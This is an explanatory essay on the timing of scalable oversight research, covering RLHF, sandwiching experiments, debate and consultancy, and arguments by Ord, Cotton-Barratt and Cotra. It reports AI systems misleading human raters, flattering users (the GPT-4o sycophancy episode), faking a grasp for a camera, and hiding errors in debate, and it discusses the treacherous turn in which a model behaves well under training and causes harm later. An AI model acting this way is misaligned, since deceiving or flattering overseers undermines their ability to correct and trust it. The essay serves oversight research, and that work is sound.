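# Running scalable oversight experiments now or waiting for more capable models

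## What an oversight experiment measures and why its date matters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that keep working when the systems outperform their supervisors at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, used the phrase more narrowly, for the difficulty of training a system towards goals that take too many resources to check often, with a cleaning robot as its example. By 2022 the concern had shifted from resources to ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the term in roughly this way, for techniques that may let less capable systems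 oversee more capable ones.

The overseer is the person, group, or weaker model that judges or trains the stronger model. In an oversight experiment, researchers give overseers a model that knows things they do not and a method for getting reliable answers out of it, then count how often the overseers end up right. Some researchers wanted to start these experiments with the models that existed in 2021, while others expected to learn little until models came close to human experts.

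### How ratings stop working

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that it could work with non-expert raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the training cycle. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. Software works out a scoring rule that would explain the person's choices. The system then practises by trial and error to raise its score, while the person keeps comparing new clips. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips.

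People can recognise a backflip without being gymnasts, but raters cannot judge every kind of work. Suppose a restaurant owner who reads no Japanese orders a Japanese menu. The owner can see that the layout is tidy, that the menu arrived on time and that each dish has a description of about the right length. If the owner tries several translators and keeps rehiring whoever produces the best-looking menus, the menus will look better but may not become more accurate, because the owner isn't choosing on accuracy. RLHF repeats that kind of choice thousands of times, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful.

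OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Because the engineers could see what had gone wrong, they were able to fix it by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check language models' answers about long stories and their short computer programs, some produced before RLHF and some after. After training, people approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and of the answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often depending on the reward used, while correctness barely changed. In one of the story setups, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The models were small,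 and the raters had three minutes per answer and ten per program, so haste explains some of their mistakes, but a wrong rating has much the same effect on training whatever its cause.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, using an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried it before release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, probably including the use of clicks.

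None of this arises in a game like Go, where the rules determine who won. Ratings matter for what researchers call fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, which have no simple automatic measure of success.

### Three parties and their rules

The standard experiment is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues worked out the rules in detail. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Cotra calls such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it could outperform some reference group of people at a particular task. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable if a modest intervention, such as further training on a few good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable in that sense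 but still does badly when someone simply asks it the question. The overseers try to recover the difference between how well the model could do and how well it does when simply asked.

The non-experts understand the task but lack the knowledge to do it reliably. They may question the model, cross-examine it, retrain it or split the work among themselves. They are not allowed to consult the experts or read anything the experts have written, so in a test on medical advice they would have no access to doctors or the medical literature. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but can't be relied on to report it faithfully. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts grade the result, ideally by comparing it with a version of the model that they have supervised themselves. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers revise the method and start another round. They want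 a method that works on the first attempt with no experts to correct it, because everyone would be in that position with a system better than any expert.

Real experiments take shortcuts. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. They also replaced the experts with a testbed, a set of questions or tasks with known answers. The answers that an experiment treats as correct are called its ground truth. Using known answers makes scoring easy and exact, but it excludes most of the fuzzy tasks that made oversight a problem.

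Another shortcut is to use a stand-in, a person or weaker model playing a role that researchers expect a future system or overseer to fill. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, kept the three roles for a test in which non-experts had to specify a website. In their large runs, one language model played the non-expert and another graded the results. They checked the simulated user against real ones, but such results are still indirect evidence about how people would perform.

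### A worked score

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, non-experts alone get 40% right, the model alone gets 60%, and experts get 90%. Non-experts who use the oversight method with the model get 75%.

The sandwiching gap is the range between unaided non-experts and experts, here 40% to 90%, and the model's 60% falls inside it as the design requires. The method took the non-experts up 35 points out of a possible 50:

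(75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.70

So the method closed 70% of the gap, but that figure overstates what oversight achieved. A non-expert who copied every answer the model gave would score 60% and close 40% of the gap without overseeing anything. Readers can't tell oversight from copying unless a report includes the model's own score. The result to explain here is the rise from 60% to 75%, which is half of the 30 points between the model and the experts. That rise is still an achievement. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

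With only 100 questions, the 75% score has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. Even if the other three scores are treated as exact, the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from 53% to 87%. The score also doesn't show what helped. The non-experts may have improved only because they spent longer on each question, and ruling that out would require a comparison group with the same model, the same time and no special method. It is also unclear from the score whether they knew which 25 answers were wrong, which matters because a supervisor who can flag doubtful answers is far more useful than one who is equally sure of all 100.

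The result is also specific to one model, whose mistakes happened to be ones these people could catch. A later model might make half as many mistakes, all of them harder to spot.

### Debate, consultancy and two kinds of gap

Researchers tested debate more often than any other method in the experiments that follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems defend answers to a question in short alternating statements, after which a judge awards the win to the one that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then decide by settling this last point instead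 of comparing every destination. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiment.

Consultancy is the usual comparison. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one unreliable expert with nobody to object. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that consultancy may be too easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also recorded how well the judge did with no help.

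In any of these designs the judge has to know less than the debaters, which experimenters can arrange in two ways. One is an information asymmetry, where the debaters read a story and the judge sees only the passages they quote. The other is a capability asymmetry, where nothing is hidden from the judge but the debaters know more or reason better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a capability asymmetry. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments before non-experts and models that rank lower on standard tests, and they concede that such rankings measure the gap only roughly.

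The right baseline depends on the kind of gap between the debaters and the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses consultancy as the baseline when the text is hidden from the judge, and the weaker judge's own unaided score when the debaters are stronger. When the text is hidden, a gain over guessing proves little, because a judge who has not seen the story will almost certainly learn something from hearing it quoted.

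### Too early and too late

Suppose we ran the same invented test with a different model, one that scores 30% alone and has no better knowledge to draw out. The non-experts would already know more than the model, so if the method failed, nobody could say whether the method was bad or the model knew too little to help. Michael and colleagues faced this ambiguity in 2023, when they suspected that GPT-4 might not yet argue well enough for debate to show an advantage.

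If the model instead scores 80%, copying its answers closes 80% of the gap, more than the 70% in the original example, even though it involves no oversight. Only 10 points remain between the model and the experts, so a test of 100 questions, with a margin of about 8 points on each score, can barely detect a method that works.

Suppose experts answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 95 correctly. If the experts' answers are used as the ground truth, even a model that got every question right would score only 90%, because it would be marked wrong on the ten questions the experts missed. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore urged research on oversight while experts could still mostly supply gold-standard answers.

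Marking can go wrong even before models become too capable for humans to mark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine exam-style questions that leading models had apparently failed. In three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and four to the model. The physicists could still work out who was right, but it took specialists in each subfield. An oversight experiment that trusted the original answer keys would have penalised overseers for accepting correct answers.

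The period in which a test is informative therefore starts and ends at different dates for different tasks. Experimenters can make it start earlier by recruiting people who know less or by giving them less time. They have much less control over when it ends, since they cannot recruit better experts than exist. An information asymmetry avoids much of this difficulty, because the story hidden from the judge determines the answer however clever the debaters become. But it tests whether a judge can cope without a document, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the eventual gap between people and superhuman systems will probably also extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

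### What an early experiment can yield

People who disagree about when to run oversight experiments often value different products of the same experiment. One product is skills and tools, including interfaces, instructions for participants, testbeds, and what researchers learn from mistakes in their first study. Michael and colleagues, for example, released their debate platform and a dataset of debates for training models. These can be useful even if the method under test failed, provided that later researchers use them.

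An oversight experiment can also compare methods. If debate and consultancy are tested on the same questions with the same judges, the experiment can show which did better. The ranking holds for those models and judges, but it may reverse with stronger models, particularly if the weaker ones argued too poorly to test debate fairly.

People most want oversight experiments to show that a method will work on later models, but this is the hardest evidence to get. Bowman and colleagues declined to claim that their own simple method would work on later models. Their questions were multiple-choice, participants saw the correct answer after each one, and some were highly confident in wrong judgements. A series of experiments with increasingly strong models is better than a single result because it can reveal a trend, but the trend might not continue if a later model tried to mislead its overseers.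 Researchers also have little to check such forecasts against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

The case for starting now is that experiments on present models build skills, tools and knowledge worth having early. This could hold even if no early result predicted anything about later systems. The case for waiting is that oversight experiments become informative only when models near expert level. This argument is strongest against early comparisons and forecasts. Anyone extending it to skills and tools would also have to show that these go out of date before they are needed.

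## Arguments about early and late research before 2021

The disagreement about oversight experiments is one case of an older question about how early to start work on a problem that is years away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked this question about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He named five factors that make an hour of work worth more at one date than another. He did not discuss oversight experiments, but all five factors apply to them.

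### Ord's five factors

Nearsightedness is the only factor that favours waiting. People understand distant problems poorly, so early work is more likely to be misdirected. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Early oversight research may study the wrong kind of system. A team that worked out in 2014 how to supervise that year's leading systems would not have had chatbots in mind. Ord pointed out in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that large language models and transformers, the design they run on, did not exist nine years earlier.

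Course setting means checking whether the current direction is right and changing it if not. This is a reason to work early, because earlier corrections save more effort. For example, an oversight experiment can show that a popular method fails before a whole field has committed to it.

Self-improvement is also a reason to start early, just as people go to university at the beginning of a career. Ord counts as self-improvement only lasting gains that need little upkeep. Learning to recruit, instruct and check raters probably qualifies, but building an interface around one year's model may not.

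Growth is work that leads other people to do more work later. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse. A published oversight experiment can contribute to growth by giving newcomers a design to copy.

Serial depth matters when stages have to happen in order. It favours starting early, because adding people later cannot make up for missing years. Ord was least sure of this factor, and the business examples Ord knew of covered a couple of years at most. Oversight research is partly serial, because a pilot exposes faults that researchers have to fix before a larger study is worth running.

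Ord concluded that people should spend more of the next decade choosing a direction, building skills and attracting others, and leave more of their research on specific risks for later decades. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. These are guesses that assume there is plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among the leading researchers in the survey was 2050.

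An oversight experiment can fall on either side of Ord's division, depending on its purpose. If researchers run one to learn whether debate will keep future systems honest, they are doing research on a specific risk, and Ord's argument supports waiting. It supports starting soon if they run the same experiment to train a team or to decide which methods deserve more work. Ord accepted that early research could help to show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or hold a movement together. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord also posted the essay, went further, arguing that concrete research teaches things that theorising cannot, which is why software developers build something small and see how it works before planning the rest. If so, it is hard to set a course without doing some direct research, and the case for starting now is stronger.

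### If capable AI comes sooner than expected

Ord's advice suits a world with decades to prepare for advanced AI, but Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that nobody knew whether there would be that much time. If advanced AI comes early, far fewer people will have worked on its safety than if it comes late.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that extra work on a problem of unknown difficulty brings diminishing returns, with the chance of success rising with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 200, so one additional year is worth about ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100.

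Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The comparison multiplies three ratios: how likely the early scenario is relative to the later one, how well aimed present work on each would be, and how much more effort the later problem would receive in total. Using median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the result was:

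0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely as the later one. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. Guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the product to about 0.46, which favours the later scenario. A second model, in which present work attracts future work, also favoured the later scenario, with a result of 0.66. The estimates support only the modest conclusion that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

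In a note added to the essay, Ord accepted this as a major reason to do some direct research early, as a hedge. For oversight, that means trying methods on existing models, because if strong systems arrive early there will be no later, better-informed round of experiments. Researchers also can't count on learning when strong systems will arrive by waiting. In 2026, Ord's 80% range for AI that transforms the world still ran from 3 years to 100.

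### People in place of models

By 2019 the obstacle was more practical, because no AI system could argue competently about a difficult question in ordinary language, as the debate method proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018 required. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) suggested running debates with people in every role, with two debaters standing in for future AI systems and a third person judging. This avoids part of the nearsightedness problem. Irving and Askell argued that humans will not change even if training methods do, so what researchers learn about judges should stay useful even if another method replaces debate.

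The design depends heavily on the choice of question. The experimenters have to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The judge also needs something to check. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless, because the judge could only guess whom to believe. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, or an exchange would be unnecessary.

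Irving and Askell had tried a game that met most of these conditions. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to show where an ear or a paw is supposed to be, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could show who was right. But a judge could also win by asking both debaters to spend 15 seconds naming details, since people find it hard to lie quickly and fluently. A trained AI system might not have that difficulty, so winning this way would not be evidence about debate between machines.

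Such experiments can test whether human judges can find the truth in a debate. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability, but that debaters would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. Nobody knew whether people were above the threshold. Experiments could also show whether training, teamwork or careful selection improves judges. The precedent was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years.

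Human debates cannot show how trained models will argue. A model rewarded for winning will learn to say whatever persuades the judge, while a human expert may have had little practice at lying about physics. The honest side can then win because its opponent is weak. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which a method succeeds in an experiment but later fails. Debaters could practise, and experimenters could keep the ones who won most often, but there might still be a better dishonest strategy that nobody had tried.

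They had more confidence in comparisons, such as a finding that one debate format beats another, and in failures. They expected alignment to become harder as systems improved, so a method that failed with people would probably fail with stronger debaters too. An early failure would also leave time to try something else. But failures can also mislead. In one of their own pilots, on theoretical computer science, a layperson picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions are weak evidence, but the first failure seems to have come from the rules rather than from a limit on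 what people can judge.

### Summaries that any reader could check

Researchers at OpenAI also studied the problem with real models, using a task that people could judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in about 35 words.

They started with a model that had learned to imitate the summaries that posters wrote themselves. They then used the same RLHF cycle that had taught the simulated robot its backflip, except that hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, 64,832 in all. A second model, called the reward model, supplied the scores, and the difference between two scores predicted which summary people would prefer. A difference of 0.5, for example, means odds of about 1.6 to 1. The summariser trained on this reward:

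reward = score − β × log(probability of the summary under the new model / its probability under the original model)

The subtracted term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries. When the researchers weakened the penalty, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually higher scores from the reward model correlated with worse summaries.

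In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, the rate was about 70%, or 65% after a correction for length, because labellers tended to favour longer summaries. Reddit posters are not expert summarisers, and the paper acknowledges that its models had probably not reached human level.

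The overseers could still evaluate these summaries because the posts were short and came from forums that a general reader could follow. A labeller who suspected an invented detail could look for it in the post. The researchers could do the same task and check the labellers' work. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Much of the disagreement was about what makes a good summary. For a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress, four labellers chose a summary that covered more of the post but contained an inaccuracy, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the point.

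There was therefore no sandwiching gap to close. Stiennon and colleagues noted that mistakes in summaries are easy to spot and that more powerful systems will probably make subtler ones. One of their next aims was to work on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. OpenAI gave the example of questions whose answers would take people a lot of research to verify, perhaps with help from AI tools.

The study did yield some of the lasting skill that Ord had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues (2020) had found in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, that their summarisers copied whole sentences, and they suspected that labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. For the new study OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Labellers also had to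 write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. It is unclear how much this improved the summaries, because the researchers also used larger models and changed the training method. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the final stage of training for the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

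### What was possible at the end of 2020

By the end of 2020, researchers could train a language model on human judgements if any careful reader could check its output. They could also study overseers who knew less than their advisers, but only if the advisers were people. No one in either line of work oversaw a model that knew more about the task than they did.

The work with people had also run into a problem. An OpenAI team that included Irving took up the 2019 proposal later that year (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often hide an error in an argument so long that even the honest debater could not find it, and that they had no fix. They thought some important decisions would therefore depend on whether people could trust what a model had learned from its training data.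 They thought this question probably called for theory or experiments on models more than for further experiments with people.

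## The 2021 case for starting with existing models

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra argued that researchers could begin overseeing models that knew more than their overseers, using models that already existed. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's training text included a great deal about illnesses and their treatment, and Cotra suspected that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, so someone who typed in their symptoms would get the sort of reply that a random internet user might have posted.

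Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they would know when they had it. Her evidence that GPT-3 could give better advice came from trying different wordings of the request, and was only suggestive.

Later models made the guess about health advice look reasonable. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, took 50 recent questions from a Reddit forum where people consult doctors and put them to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four medical practitioners rated the models' answers and, for each question, the most popular reply from a user the forum had tagged as a physician. The models' answers drew significantly fewer negative ratings than the physicians' replies on nine of ten criteria, including accuracy and safety, and about as many on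 the tenth, the use of references. Unpaid forum replies are a weak standard for doctors' advice, but a stronger one than advice from the strangers Cotra had in mind. Because clinicians did the rating, the study did not test whether laypeople could have supervised the models.

Cotra wanted to experiment on fuzzy tasks, which have no score such as a win or a loss to train on. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, would therefore have made a poor subject. Top players probably cannot recognise some of its moves as good, but training on wins and losses is enough to bring out its ability.

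One reader said "narrowly superhuman" was an odd name for GPT-3, which arguably knew more than the average person about almost anything people write about. Cotra agreed the label was awkward. She was looking for tasks where a model seemed to do badly mainly because of misalignment and only secondarily because it lacked ability, though she thought the line between the two was blurry.

### The project formula

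Cotra's formula starts with a useful fuzzy task, such as summarising or giving advice, that a leading model could probably do much better than some reference group. The group might be workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Researchers then look for a procedure that lets the workers train the model to do the task better than they could themselves, and ideally better than they could recognise without help. The procedure must not depend on what the researchers know about the subject, or it would not carry over to other subjects.

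The researchers also have to argue or demonstrate that the human work would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. A method in which raters check every line of a one-page answer would fail, because a 100-page answer would take them 100 times as long. After training the model, the researchers study its behavior and try to remove faults such as lying.

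Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. The summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues came closest, but its labellers could judge the summaries without help. Cotra still counted its quality control as progress because it produced better results than naive use of the ratings would have.

Projects qualified to varying degrees, and a project counted more when it was less obvious how to train the model for the task. Cotra wanted researchers to fine-tune an existing model, preferably one with far more than a billion parameters, because a larger model was more likely to have abilities that nobody had yet drawn out. Making a model bigger did not count, so training GPT-4 would not have qualified. Work on self-driving cars mostly did not qualify either, because engineers can score driving with simple measures such as the distance to the next car. The finished model was also supposed to be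 useful. Cotra suspected that if the task was neither valuable nor interesting, the alignment problem had been too easy.

### Three sandwiches

Cotra proposed sandwiching as a step beyond the summarisation work. In all three of her examples, experts train a model first, and its performance becomes the target for people who know less.

In the coding example, software engineers use demonstrations and feedback to teach a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles, then try to get equally good results. In the question-answering example, specialists in a field such as economics or physics train a model to write long answers, and people who know very little about the field try to match them. In the translation example, people fluent in both English and French train the model, and people who are fluent in one of the languages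 and have at most a dictionary for the other try to match them.

Translation shows how hard this can be. An English speaker who knows no French could have the French text translated back into English, which would expose a missing sentence. It probably wouldn't expose French that is grammatical but rude, or a mistranslated word that translates back to the original English word.

Cotra expected a solution to combine several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant papers. Researchers could split a hard judgement among many people, get the model to explain its reasoning in simpler terms, or learn to separate a worker's good judgements from their mistakes. In a reply to a reader, she said she should have emphasised more that the experts, and any data from them, must be kept out of this second stage.

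The post gave Cotra's personal view and stated that Open Philanthropy was not looking for grant applications on the topic. But on 28 October 2021, the organisation issued a request for proposals that included this line of research (abergal, 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra asked for projects in which non-experts would evaluate work that required expertise, such as legal advice or programming, preferably with GPT-3 or another large language model.

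Some of the suggestions in the call went beyond the original three examples. In one, researchers would study how a model ends up behaving when it is rewarded for making money in a negotiation game and also gets feedback from human raters who cannot reliably detect lies. Another needs no experts. People judge the same kind of work after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, and researchers train a model on those judgements, then test whether it can predict what people conclude after five hours. Cotra also wanted studies of how results change as people spend more hours on the work, which would answer the formula's question about human work with measurements.

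### How early work was supposed to help

The broadest argument was that engineers make progress by building prototypes and improving them, and that people who will have to align systems smarter than themselves should practise on the most similar systems available. Serious problems might then appear first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while researchers still had time to study them.

People worried most about the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it is aware that it is being trained, then causes harm after training. Cotra was very unsure how much work on GPT-3 would help with this, and called it a weakness of her proposed projects. She hoped that milder versions would come first and that people used to working with large models would know where to look for them. Other researchers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this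 objection more forcefully.

Cotra described three more specific ways early projects could reduce the risk. One was by building practical know-how and infrastructure. If successful alignment relies on human feedback, a lot may depend on details such as how researchers choose and train the judges, word the questions and combine the answers. A platform that collects good feedback on demand would also help. Cotra expected people to develop most of this eventually without special effort, but early work would bring it sooner and make it better. That would matter most if advanced AI arrived quickly, the scenario on which Cotton-Barratt had put extra weight.

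Early work could also make AI more helpful in the years before superintelligence. If researchers drew out each generation's full ability at fuzzy tasks, people would have better forecasts, policy advice and research assistance by the time the next generation arrived. It is currently easier to train a model to increase clicks or revenue than to do good science, which gives an advantage to people who want clicks or revenue. Cotra thought progress on fuzzy tasks would shrink that advantage. She also raised the possibility that models could go from barely useful to extraordinarily useful almost overnight, because nobody had worked out how to use them earlier. She doubted the strong version of this, since somebody would probably have noticed the opportunity.

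The remaining route was to find or check a long-term solution. People working with large models could test theorists' ideas, such as iterated amplification. In that method, a person with several AI assistants answers hard questions, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the next assistants. Theorists were mostly looking for a method that would work under nearly the worst possible assumptions about how models learn. Cotra thought it quite plausible that no such method exists but that something simpler works for the models people actually build. People could find that out only by experimenting on those models.

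Some people argued that this route was the only one that really mattered, because the tools and the helpful assistants would be developed anyway. They preferred projects designed to test a particular long-term proposal, usually Paul Christiano's. Cotra replied that Christiano's plans might look quite different in a year or two and that few people understood them well enough to design a good test. She estimated that solutions accounted for between a third and three quarters of the total value, and no more than 90%, with the rest coming from know-how and more helpful AI.

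Cotra did not show how she reached the estimate, and it should probably be read as a rough opinion. But it explains how someone could doubt that early results would predict later ones and still want to start in 2021, if they believed the know-how would last.

### More people, more money

Cotra thought the new line of work could grow in a way that other alignment research could not. Theoretical work seemed to require a rare kind of taste, and much of mainstream machine learning safety was mathematically dense. Training models on human feedback mostly required software engineering, managing contractors and common sense. A good software engineer might retrain in 6 to 12 months and join a team under one experienced researcher. Each new model would bring new tasks, so the field could keep absorbing a fixed share of all machine learning work, perhaps 1% or 5%. Funders and other scientists would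 also find the results easier to judge than theory. Ord had considered this kind of growth one of the best uses of early effort, though in 2021 only a few organisations offered such jobs.

Cotra argued that a company would go about this work differently, in response to the objection that companies already want useful models and will pay for the work themselves. A company would make the model bigger, choose the easiest profitable tasks, hire the best raters and add fixes that worked for a single product. Sandwiching deliberately does without the best raters, which makes no commercial sense. She guessed that work with human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for AI as a whole and tens of millions for other alignment research.

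Cotra's evidence that the area was neglected came from the summarisation project. Christiano had led it out of concern about long-term risk, and she thought it reasonably likely that without him nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. A year's head start has some value, but the estimate also suggests that others would have followed soon. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, in November 2022, companies needed no encouragement to work on the technique. Experiments in which researchers handicap the raters probably stayed neglected for longer.

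Cotra worried more that impressive demonstrations might attract investment and speed up AI. She calculated that spending on AI was about 100 times spending on the kind of work she proposed. A dollar spent on that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it expanded the safety work, and she thought this unlikely.

ChatGPT made it look less unlikely that research would pass Cotra's mark of 100 to 1. In early 2023 a critic of Christiano's work estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of investment in AI and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. If so, the investment due to RLHF was more than 100 times the cost of the research behind it, unless that research had cost more than $50 million. Christiano thought that training the model on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well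 as RLHF. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable, but by the same argument much of its benefit would have happened anyway too.

### Projects that might have to wait

Cotra conceded that models might still be too weak for the more ambitious projects, which needed them to help raters meaningfully, take part in debates, or do work that people could not check. She thought this could change within a couple of years because the leading models were growing so quickly. In the meantime, she recommended more projects like the summarisation one, with researchers watching for chances to push a model past what its raters could evaluate. Researchers still had a lot to learn about RLHF, even on tasks where the raters could tell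 good work from bad. The idea was also very new, since by Cotra's account researchers had no access to models that could beat people at any fuzzy task until about 2019.

Someone who said in 2021 that GPT-3 was too weak for a fair test of debate disagreed with Cotra only if they also thought that the practice projects were a poor use of the intervening years, or that the wait for more capable models would be much longer than she expected.

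Researchers would also need a way to tell a bad method from a model that was still too weak. Sandwiching partly solves this by having experts train the model first. If doctors can train the model to give good health advice and laypeople cannot, the model has the ability and the laypeople's method is at fault. If the doctors fail too, the model is probably too weak, and the researchers can try again with the next one. An experiment that skips the expert-trained model to save money loses this check.

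### Models that no expert can mark

Sandwiching stops working once a model is better than every available expert, because nobody can then set the target. Cotra discussed this in an appendix and said she was very unsure what the work would look like by that point.

Cotra started by assuming that methods which work inside the sandwiching gap have a good chance of still working just above it, provided that the experts' knowledge has not slipped into the tools that help the non-experts, and that similar tools have worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. If a method had helped beginners supervise a model that knew as much as a student, and students supervise one that knew as much as a professor, she saw no particular reason for it to fail when the model became slightly better than the best professor. Researchers could then do most of the research while experts could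 still mark the results.

The argument is reasonable for a small step, which is all Cotra claimed, but it is much weaker for a model far above human level. It would also fail if models began to behave differently once no expert could catch them, which is the treacherous turn again. After Cotra later wrote about how naive uses of human feedback could lead to an AI takeover, a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic because researchers could use it to test more careful methods, including versions of debate.

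The appendix also proposed ways to check a model that had surpassed the experts, using a stock-picking model as the example. Researchers could give the same assistance to professional analysts and to ordinary people, and have each group train its own model. If the assistance is good enough, the analysts' expertise should no longer matter and the two models should behave alike. Any difference in behavior would mean that something is missing from the assistance. Matching behavior is encouraging, though both groups could have missed the same thing.

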